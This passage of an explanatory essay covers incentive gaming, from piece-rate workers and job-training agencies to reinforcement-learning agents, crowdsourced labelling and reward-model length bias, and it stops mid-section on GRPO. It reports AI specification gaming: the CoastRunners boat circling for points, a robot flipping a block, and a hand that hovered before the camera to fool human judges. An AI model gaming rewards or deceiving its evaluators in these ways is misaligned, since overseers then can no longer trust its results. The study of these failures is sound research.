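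Other studies that Heywood and colleagues summarise also find that checks matter. Nagin and colleagues (2002) found that telephone fundraisers cheated less when they were monitored more closely. In Malawi, Guiteras and Jack (2012) found that monitoring led workers to produce better work but somewhat less of it. In an experiment on tree thinning, Shi (2010) found that workers on a piece rate did more work than those on hourly pay, and the quality was no worse. They had to redo any sampled trees that fell below the standard, much as Safelite's installers had to refit broken glass.

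Choosing the right workers can replace some of the checking. In Shenzhen, interns who found the work meaningful made fewer errors and typed nearly 700 more words a day. Business students and interns who thought other internships were hard to find also did better on both counts, while those who had expected higher pay typed more but made more errors. Heywood and colleagues used these traits to compare "committed" and "uncommitted" workers. They projected that committed workers on flat pay with few checks would produce almost the same quantity and quality as uncommitted workers on piece rates with many checks. An employer could therefore spend money on recruitment or on supervision, whichever is cheaper. However, these attitudes were reported in a survey and not randomly assigned, so some students may have found the work more meaningful because they typed well.

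Some employers do better by giving up piece rates. Heywood and colleagues cite a shoe manufacturer, studied by Freeman and Kleiner (2005), whose productivity fell but whose quality and profitability rose after it abandoned them. The extra defects under its piece rates had outweighed the extra output, whereas the reverse was probably true in Fujian.

### Reports timed to win a bonus

A target can also distort the count even when every unit is sound. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied US agencies that provided publicly funded job training and could win bonuses for good results. It found that the agencies timed their reports to increase their chances of a bonus.

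Suppose an agency earns a bonus if 60% of the trainees it reports this year have found work. Of its 100 trainees who have finished, 55 have jobs. If it reports all 100, it misses the target. If it holds back ten of the jobless trainees until next year, it reports 55 successes out of 90, or 61%, and wins the bonus without making a false report or changing any trainee's situation.

Agencies gamed the metric here without lowering quality. Tracing every trainee to an agency does little to prevent this, because the agency chooses when trainees are counted and the funder can still misjudge its performance. A fixed reporting date would remove that choice, but an agency could then game the count in another way, for example by choosing trainees who were likely to find work anyway.

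### Twice as many pull requests

In software, the count is often the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review before merging. A 2026 study by He and colleagues examined a "2×" mandate to double output. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, while the share that reviewers merged and the share that developers later reverted, or undid, both stayed flat. On these measures, the result resembles Safelite's, with far more output and no apparent loss of quality.

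When the rate of bad changes stays flat but volume doubles, the number of bad changes doubles too. For example, developers who used to revert 2 out of 100 pull requests would now revert about 4 out of 209.

The merge rate also depends on the reviewers. When the number of requests doubles, reviewers must either spend twice as long on them or give each one half as much attention. If they give each one less attention, they miss more of the problems that would have led them to reject it, so the merge rate can stay flat while the code gets worse. The developers can also split one large change into two small ones. Small changes are easier to get right and to approve, so splitting could raise the count and hold both rates steady even if the amount of useful work did not change.

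Reverts reveal only the faults that someone notices and considers serious enough to undo. Developers often leave a faulty change in place and repair it with another pull request, so under a mandate to produce more pull requests, a careless change can add two to the count. Under Safelite's rule, by contrast, an installer earned nothing for fixing his own bad work. Software teams can usually find out who wrote a faulty line, because their tools record the author of every change, but noticing the fault is harder. Code that works but is difficult to modify may cause no visible trouble for years, and by then its author may have left.

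In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. According to an account from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the highest figure, coding activity per release more than doubled. Some of the extra work may have gone into larger or better releases, and some may have been waiting for people to review and test it. The study measured the effect of AI tools, not of a reward, so it is not evidence of gaming. But a manager who judged the tools by coding activity would have greatly overestimated the increase in releases.

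## Learning agents rewarded for each event (1998–2018)

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the problem of volume-based rewards when training agents, programs that act step by step in a game or simulation and learn from the rewards that follow. Agents have no restraints like those on Safelite's installers, who had to repair their own bad work unpaid, or on journal referees, who had a reputation to protect. Two agents became well known for collecting rewards by going round in circles. In 1999, three computer scientists worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without encouraging this.

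### A bicycle that circled its starting point

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Jette Randløv (1998), a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, described training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. The agent received data on the bicycle's tilt and the angle of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned to stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Learning from so little feedback is slow, but Randløv pointed out the great advantage that the designer only has to specify which outcomes are good or bad, and doesn't need to know the right action.

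In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. An untrained agent falls often, so it can learn to balance from a penalty for falling. Reaching a distant goal is harder to learn if the only reward is for arriving, because an agent that wanders at random may never get there.

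In their first experiments, the researchers rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The researchers acknowledged that their reward function had encouraged this, in a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the later mathematical work.

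Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained and the goal is far away. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap and loses those 60 metres on the other half without a penalty. Every lap therefore earns the reward for 60 metres of progress, even though the bicycle ends up where it began.

Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), describe the agent as circling the goal, which makes it seem closer to success than it was. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the combined task.

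### A boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that played the video game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

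The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

OpenAI's assumption was reasonable, because most people who play a racing game try to finish the race, and among them a high score probably does go with good racing. That connection failed once training selected for the score alone, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The agent earned its score through genuine hits and did not tamper with it. Anyone who saw only the benchmark results would have concluded that it raced better than a person.

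### How a loop earns more than the goal

Both agents exploited a loop, a series of actions that returns an agent to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Whether an agent does better by looping or by finishing depends partly on the weight given to later rewards. Researchers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value with each step.

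Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal worth 10. It earns 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. If it walks straight there, its steps are worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹ = 9.56.

It reaches the goal on the tenth step, which adds 10 × 0.99⁹ = 9.14, for a total of about 19. If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50.3.

The agent can do even better by walking nine steps and then moving back and forth just short of the goal, which earns about 54. The goal would have to be worth almost 49 for finishing to be the best choice.

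More generally, if the discounted rewards in one lap of n steps add up to S, repeating the lap forever earns S/(1 − γⁿ), which is positive whenever S is. If no step in the lap carries a penalty, this total grows as γ approaches 1. In this example, lowering γ to 0.9 would make walking to the goal, which would earn 10.4, better than stepping back and forth, which would earn only 5.3. But it would also reduce the present value of the goal from 9.14 to 3.87, and a goal 100 steps away would be worth almost nothing.

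Penalizing the agent for each step does not necessarily help either. In an example from Klassen's lecture, a bicycle loses 1 point for every move along a short track and gains 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a forward move gains 2 points and a backward move loses 1. The bicycle then gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this without limit.

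An agent can collect rewards by repeating a very short loop of actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a soccer-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate rapidly. A language model that earns credit for each reasoning step could similarly add steps that make no progress.

Workers in Baker's model of incentive contracts only pad their output up to a point, because each extra bit of padding takes more effort than the last. A software agent has no such limit unless its designer builds one in, so it keeps circling for as long as the simulation runs.

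### Rewarding the change in a score

The obvious correction to the bicycle's reward is to penalise movement away from the goal. In the ten-step example, a penalty of 1 for each step away reduces the value of stepping back and forth from 50.3 to 0.5. Half a point remains because each penalty comes one step after the reward it should cancel and is therefore discounted slightly more.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a correction that works exactly. The designer gives every state a score, Φ, called a potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus of

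F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A move to a better state usually earns a bonus, and a move back to a worse one usually loses it. To see what the bonuses are worth altogether, suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. After discounting, its first three bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The first term on each line cancels the second term on the next. After n steps, all that remains is

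γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the agent continues forever and Φ stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. If the simulation stops at the goal, the designer sets Φ to zero there, which also removes the term. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus can't make looping better than finishing.

In the ten-step example, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the goal. Φ starts at −10, so the bonuses are worth 10 in total, whatever the agent does.

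| Reward added to the goal's 10 | Walk to the goal | Step back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 0 |
| 1 for each step towards the goal | 18.7 | 50.3 |
| The same, and −1 for each step away | 18.7 | 0.5 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 19.1 | 10 |

With the potential-based bonus, walking to the goal beats stepping back and forth by 9.1, exactly as it does with no bonus at all.

Klassen gives another form of the proof, which applies to each decision. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Adding the bonus changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. A similar identity holds for any fixed way of behaving, so nearly optimal behaviour also stays nearly optimal.

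Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best behaviour in some environments. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a bonus safely, but without a general guarantee.

### Choosing a useful potential

A bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged can still help an agent find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates during learning as an agent that has no bonuses but starts with the potential Φ added to its value estimates. A good potential therefore shortens learning, but a bad one may lengthen it because the agent has to unlearn those starting estimates.

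The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In one test, an agent had to cross a square grid from corner to corner and lost 1 point for each step. It moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and also tried half that estimate.

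Another test had the agent collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly from the start, the potential was

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5.

Each new flag raises Φ by a fifth of t. The agent can't collect this increase twice, because the state records which flags the agent has. CoastRunners, by contrast, gave points for hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. A designer can reward a count of intermediate achievements, as long as the reward is based on the change in a recorded total and the agent can't reset that total without a penalty.

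The agent earns the change in Φ at each step. If it earned the current value of Φ instead, and Φ were positive and highest near the goal, it could earn more by waiting there than by finishing. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of humanoid robots, compares the two methods.

*ELLA* (2021) limits bonuses more directly. It rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder task, but caps the total bonus for each instruction in an attempt, so the agent can't keep earning by repeating one. If the agent completes the whole task, the bonuses are subtracted at the end, so success is worth the same as it would be without them. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so they must be small compared with the reward for success.

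Reward shaping often works well. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* mentions its success in the complex video game Dota 2. The bicycle and boat examples show that reward loops can arise, but two striking failures are little evidence of how often they do.

### When the main reward is wrong

The guarantee from Ng and colleagues covers only the rewards that a designer adds. It preserves whatever behaviour earns the most main reward, including bad behaviour. In CoastRunners, the main reward was the score, and circling in the lagoon earned more of it than racing. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course, circling would have kept the same advantage. To prevent this, OpenAI would first have had to make finishing the race the main reward.

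Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the boat's targets as a badly designed shaping reward. That fits how people usually see the game, as a race to be won. It fits less well with OpenAI's account, in which the agent scored by hitting targets and got no separate reward for finishing.

An agent can also exploit a wrong main reward without any loop. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A potential-based bonus could not have corrected this, because the flipped block satisfied the main reward. The designers would have had to specify more about the result, such as the red block's orientation and position. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm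 can make such omissions more serious, because it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 mathematical paper by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, suggests that perfect substitutes for the intended reward are rare. If an agent can choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, raising one reward is guaranteed never to lower another only in trivial cases, such as when one of the rewards is constant. Useful pairs of rewards with this guarantee do exist if the agent has a limited set of behaviours to choose from. The result shows that harm is possible, but does not estimate how likely training is to cause it.

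OpenAI proposed relying less on rewards written in advance. An agent could imitate people who finish the race, or people could judge its attempts. A small amount of such feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But human judgement can also be a faulty measure. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded.

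## Paid crowds label data for machine learning (2006–2022)

Machine learning researchers have used volume-based rewards for people as well as for software agents. From the mid-2000s, many bought labels on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks that Amazon opened in 2005. The tasks suited a piece rate because they were short, separate and easy to count.

A buyer on Mechanical Turk posts a batch of tasks at a fixed price each, often a few cents. Workers choose tasks and submit answers. The buyer then either approves each answer and pays for it, or rejects it and pays nothing. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, and many buyers admit only workers with a high approval rate. If the buyer does nothing within a set time, Amazon approves the work automatically.

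Refusing to pay for rejected work resembles the rule at Safelite, where installers earned nothing for a windshield that broke, but the threat of rejection works only if somebody checks the work. A buyer who approves everything unread is paying a plain piece rate. One who rejects too freely drives away careful workers, who lose the fee and damage their record when he wrongly rejects their work.

### Higher rates and bonuses for accuracy

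Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, tested whether paying workers more per task improves their work. They asked 611 Mechanical Turk workers to put sets of traffic-camera images in chronological order. Each worker was randomly assigned to be paid nothing, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents per set. Workers who were paid more sorted more sets but were no more accurate.

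Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring. Workers paid more per set also thought each set was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others and were no more motivated to take care.

The higher rates did not reduce accuracy either, although the multitask model suggests they might. One possible reason is that these workers decided when to stop. They could earn more by sorting images for longer, whereas the factory workers in Fujian had a fixed working day and could raise their output only by working faster.

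In a second experiment, with word-search puzzles, the unit of payment mattered more than the rate. Workers paid for each completed puzzle did better work, for less money, than those paid for each word they found. Someone paid by the word can collect the easy words and move on, without finding the hard ones needed to complete the puzzle.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) tested bonuses for accuracy in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. The bonuses improved quality in some tasks, such as proofreading, but not in others. The researchers concluded that a bonus helps only when extra effort produces better work. A proofreader who reads a page twice will find more mistakes, but someone who can't read a scrawled word may still be unable to read it after another minute. Where bonuses did help, the exact standard for earning one mattered little, but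 the bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice.

A bonus for accuracy may have to be very large if hurrying is profitable. The labeller in the earlier example, who earns $1 per label, makes $10 an hour by working carefully and $20 by hurrying. A bonus for each label in an accurate batch must exceed $1 before careful work pays better, which more than doubles the price of a label. Withholding payment for inaccurate batches would give her the same reason to slow down without raising the price.

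Ho and colleagues also found signs that workers already see ordinary pay as partly dependent on quality, because they expect buyers to reject very poor work. This may explain why quality is often tolerable when buyers pay a nominally flat fee per task. A buyer who never rejects work still relies on that expectation, which workers may eventually lose.

### Gold questions

Buyers needed a cheaper way to find bad work than redoing it, and many mixed in gold questions, whose answers they already knew. How much these catch depends on their number and the pass mark. If a worker answers each of 10 yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, the chance that she gets at least 8 right is

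45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

For someone who guesses at random, p is 0.5 and the chance is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. The table compares a guesser with the careful and hasty labellers from the earlier example.

| Chance of passing 10 gold questions | At least 8 right | At least 9 right | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser (50% accurate) | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Hasty labeller (80%) | 68% | 38% | 11% |
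| Careful labeller (95%) | 99% | 91% | 60% |

A pass mark of 8 stops nearly all the guessers but lets through more than two-thirds of the hasty labellers. If a labeller who fails loses her pay for the batch, hurrying earns an average of 68% of $20 an hour, or about $13.60, while careful work earns just under $10. With a pass mark of 9, careful work earns more, at about $9.10 an hour compared with about $7.50 for hurrying, but careful labellers lose their pay for one batch in eleven through bad luck.

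A longer test separates the two kinds of worker better. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 90, a careful labeller still passes 99% of the time, but a hasty one only 0.6%. A buyer can get some of the same benefit by repeating a short test and dismissing anyone who fails. After five tests of 10 questions with a pass mark of 8, 94% of careful labellers remain and only 14% of hasty ones. Both methods use labelling time that produces no new data, and workers may learn to recognise questions that come up repeatedly.

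Many screening tests are too easy to detect hasty work. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a survey in which each online worker wrote answers to 15 real questions and 3 screening questions. One screening question asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", and another asked what someone on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. These questions catch people who type nonsense, and perhaps some who paste in a chatbot's reply, but a worker can pass them and still rush the real questions.

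Tests at the start of a job have a similar weakness. *WebShop* (2022), a simulated shopping site for testing AI agents, paid workers $0.70 for each shopping task they completed. To qualify, workers had to average more than 0.75 out of 1 on five examples. Yet in the later evaluation, one worker it had classed as an expert scored 45.8 out of 100 and fully succeeded in only 10% of tasks. *WebShop* attributes some common failures, such as choosing a product with the wrong options, to impatience. Luck may also have helped this worker qualify, since a mediocre worker can easily do well on five examples.

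Buyers have also used speed as a warning sign. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, discarded results from workers who spent less than a few seconds on each question, and offered a bonus to those who were more accurate than average. The minimum time removes people who click without reading, but not those who read a question once when they should read it twice.

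### Repeated labels and majority votes

Another common check was to ask several workers the same question and take the majority answer. If three hasty labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

A vote among five of these hasty labellers is right 94.2% of the time, and a vote among seven is right 96.7% of the time. A single careful labeller is right 95% of the time, so at the same price per label, the buyer must pay for seven hasty labels to beat one careful one. Voting is therefore an expensive way to correct for haste. It makes more sense when the question is so hard that even careful people often get it wrong.

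Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most labellers share. A buyer who punishes workers for disagreeing with the majority gives careful labellers a reason to answer as hasty ones do.

### Lower quality on Mechanical Turk after 2018

In the summer of 2018, researchers who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk began to report large numbers of nonsensical answers. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared data collected before, during and after that summer. More participants failed checks for valid responses, a standard personality questionnaire became less reliable, and some well-established findings no longer appeared. Screening out people who failed the checks restored much of the lost data quality.

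Many researchers first suspected bots, programs that fill in forms automatically. *The Shape of and Solutions to the MTurk Quality Crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) examined respondents who hid their location by using virtual private servers, which are rented remote computers, to enter surveys for which they weren't eligible. Across 38 studies, it found that this fraud had recently increased but was not new, and that it came with especially poor data. A server address can't show whether a person or a program gave the answers, so this evidence fits careless people as well as bots.

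The piece rate alone can't explain the decline, because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fee per task both before and after 2018. The difference was in who, or what, collected the fees. Paying by the task still adds to the motive for fraud, since someone with several accounts can earn fees from each without appearing to work impossible hours. But buyers can respond by verifying workers' identities without changing how they pay.

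Anthropic's experience also suggests that the choice of workers matters separately from how they are paid. Bai and colleagues noticed considerably lower quality from Mechanical Turk's general and international workforces than from US-based workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, though all of them earned a fee per task. The researchers relied on spot checks and did not study the difference systematically.

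### Hourly pay at OpenAI

In the late 2010s, AI developers began paying people to compare texts written by language models. The usual checks worked less well for this task because a gold question needs a right answer, and two sensible people may prefer different summaries of the same article.

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues left quality control to the labelling company Scale AI. Scale built test questions from cases where several trusted labellers agreed, and sometimes compared workers' answers with a few labels from the researchers. The resulting labels were useful but not as good as the researchers' own. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, which the researchers did not, and a test based on agreement among labellers can't reveal a preference they share.

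OpenAI supervised its next project much more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid labellers an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. The researchers mention this in a footnote without giving a reason. They also gave labellers paid training, answered their questions in a shared chat room and showed them cases where they had disagreed with others. Before comparing two summaries, labellers had to write down what each seemed to mean without having seen the original post. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities, but a labeller paid per comparison would want to skip it.

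Speed still mattered under hourly pay. New labellers had to meet a minimum standard for both speed and agreement with the researchers, who later dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers could therefore lose the job for working too slowly, but rushing did not raise their hourly pay.

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Ordinary gold questions would be unfair with this much disagreement. If the researchers used 10 of their own choices as gold questions and set the pass mark at 8, a labeller with 77% agreement would fail about 40% of the time. A researcher tested against another researcher's choices would fail more than half the time.

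Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers had disagreed with researchers independently of one another, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The shortfall could mean that labellers shared some preferences, that some comparisons were much harder than others, or that the researchers' choices were inconsistent.

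Despite this gain, the researchers usually bought only one label per comparison so that they could cover as many comparisons as possible. In their experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that trend held, using the same number of labels on a third as many comparisons would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points, not counting any benefit from cleaner labels. They also found that removing workers with poorer agreement did not help, and that keeping low-confidence labels worked better than discarding them. The principal here had good reason to want volume, even though it did not pay its labellers by volume.

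*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the labelling behind InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. It kept the team small so that the researchers could communicate closely with people working full-time. Most comparisons were again labelled by only one contractor each, this time because of cost. The paper's account of the hiring does not specify whether the contractors earned an hourly wage or a fee per task. In a survey, 17 of the 19 labellers who replied agreed that the pay was fair.

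The InstructGPT project also shows that a count of comparisons can mislead. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, but the pairs are closely related. When the researchers shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning details that did not carry over to new examples. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. A vendor charging per comparison could have billed for 36 units after a labeller ranked nine responses once.

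In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and paid contractors by the hour rather than by the task. They gave prospective contractors a few hours of paid trial work and checked it by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller. Each comparison took about 10 minutes, or nearly 17 hours in total per labeller, so thorough testing was expensive even for a small team.

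These projects could also trace poor work to the person who did it. In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a second labeller often commented in detail on the first one's work, and the first had a chance to respond. Such close contact probably discourages haste, however labellers are paid.

### Fees per task at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues sent their most important tasks to a core group of about 30 people, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week, so on average each produced around four to six times as much as an Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to pay, which encouraged quicker conversations, and partly to the Mechanical Turk workers choosing to do more work. They don't separate the two effects,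 so the ratio doesn't measure how much faster people work on a piece rate.

The researchers had also chosen their Mechanical Turk workers partly by volume. They first looked at the most prolific workers, about 20 people who together had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. This vetted the crowd efficiently, but the researchers might never have noticed a slow, careful worker.

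Agreement with researchers was lower at Anthropic than in the two OpenAI projects that reported hourly pay.

| Project | Pay | Main checks on labellers | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hourly | Paid training, minimum speed and agreement, shared questions | 77% on one set, about 73% overall |
| Nakano and colleagues | Hourly | Paid trial, about 100 shared comparisons | 74% |
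| Bai and colleagues | Mostly per task | Spot checks of writing | About 63% |

Hourly pay cannot be credited with the whole difference. OpenAI trained its labellers to share the researchers' judgement, whereas Anthropic largely let workers decide what counted as helpful. Anthropic's researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one with stricter checks. The projects also used different texts and handled ties differently. Ouyang and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about agreement rates, because a separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other more often (77% of the time) than those who had passed it (73%).

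More direct evidence of metric gaming comes from red teaming, where people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that its developer can correct it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attempts by 324 workers. Anthropic recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, earning $15 to $19, and a worker who finished four would earn twice as much.

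Anthropic asked the workers to be creative, but some reused a template that asked the model for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. With 20 groups and 26 letters, a worker could produce 520 attempts with almost no thought. Each was a real conversation and counted towards the worker's pay, but the later ones would have taught the researchers very little. Ganguli and colleagues blamed the fee per task. They did not report how common the template was or compare its use between workers paid per task and the 17 Upwork workers, who earned $20 an hour.

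About 50 of the workers made 80% of the attempts, or roughly 600 each. Output can be concentrated even without a piece rate, because some people work many more hours than others. In the WebGPT project, which paid its contractors by the hour, 5 of the 56 supplied about half the data. Ganguli and colleagues found that their main comparisons between models held up after they adjusted for differences between workers and between the two platforms.

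Anthropic used Upwork for the separate job of reviewing the conversations and paid at least $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues explain the choice of hourly pay more fully than the OpenAI papers explain theirs, but their reason was the workers' welfare. Professionals who moderate harmful online content had told them that quotas make reading it more stressful, and recommended paying for time.

Developers can discourage templates without paying by the hour. *Mind2Web* (2023), which collected tasks for AI agents that use websites, asked workers to propose up to five tasks at a time. It paid 5 cents for each set of proposals, accepted or not, and 80 cents for each accepted task that the worker then demonstrated successfully. Researchers read every proposal, rejected those that were poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stopped offering a website once it had about 20 tasks. A worker could earn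 about $4 by proposing and demonstrating five good new tasks, but only 5 cents by submitting five versions of an existing one.

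## Language models rewarded for length, steps and points (2020–2026)

Anthropic knowingly paid its red-teamers by volume, but developers can also reward a language model for volume without intending to. The reward can come to depend on volume through the judgments of people who compare answers, a division in the training formula, or how the developer combines scores for the parts of an answer.

### How reward models came to favour long answers

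A reward model learns from labellers' comparisons, so it picks up any pattern in their choices. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the formula for comparisons given earlier, the reward model fits their choices by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. If the longer answers were typically twice as long, and the reward model adds the same amount for each further doubling, an answer eight times as long scores 1.2 points more for the same content. The reward model then predicts that people would prefer it 77% of the time. RL therefore rewards a language model for writing much longer answers, even though the labellers had only a slight preference between answers of ordinary length.

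In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that their trained models wrote longer summaries than people had. When the researchers adjusted for length, the judges' preference for the models' summaries shrank by about five percentage points, but most of the advantage remained.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in question-answering models. On three datasets, RL with reward models raised the reward largely by making answers longer. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that scored only length, they still got most of the improvement that ordinary RL had brought. However, another language model judged the improvement, and such judges also tend to favour longer answers, which may partly explain the similar results. After trying a range of remedies, the researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from the reward models.

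One simple remedy is to subtract a little from the score for each word. This takes almost no computing, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty. Some long answers are better because they contain something the short ones lack, so a penalty large enough to cancel the whole preference for length will also remove detail that people wanted.

The way developers pay labellers may contribute to models being rewarded for length. A labeller paid per comparison can save time by treating length as a sign of effort, so paying for volume would lead to the model being rewarded for longer answers. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the behaviour of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who preferred answers with broken web links because they had not clicked on them.

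### When the score rises and quality falls

A flawed reward model does little harm while the language model stays close to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues found that as they trained harder against their reward model, its scores for the summaries kept rising, but people came to like the summaries less.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, because they needed far more judgements than they could buy from people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

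The simplest way to optimise is to generate several answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the starting model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. A developer who watched only the proxy would see improvement all the way. RL followed a related curve that also rose and fell.

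Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results but needed more labels and computing. In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping early, so it helped less than one might hope. Stopping early takes little extra work, but the developer needs a measure other than the proxy to know when to stop. The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiments show the harm from copying a judge imperfectly, but not the effect of human judges' own mistakes.

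### A division that spares long wrong answers

Training can favour length even when the grader makes no mistakes. GRPO, the RL method behind DeepSeek's R1, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the scores. Training then makes the words of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

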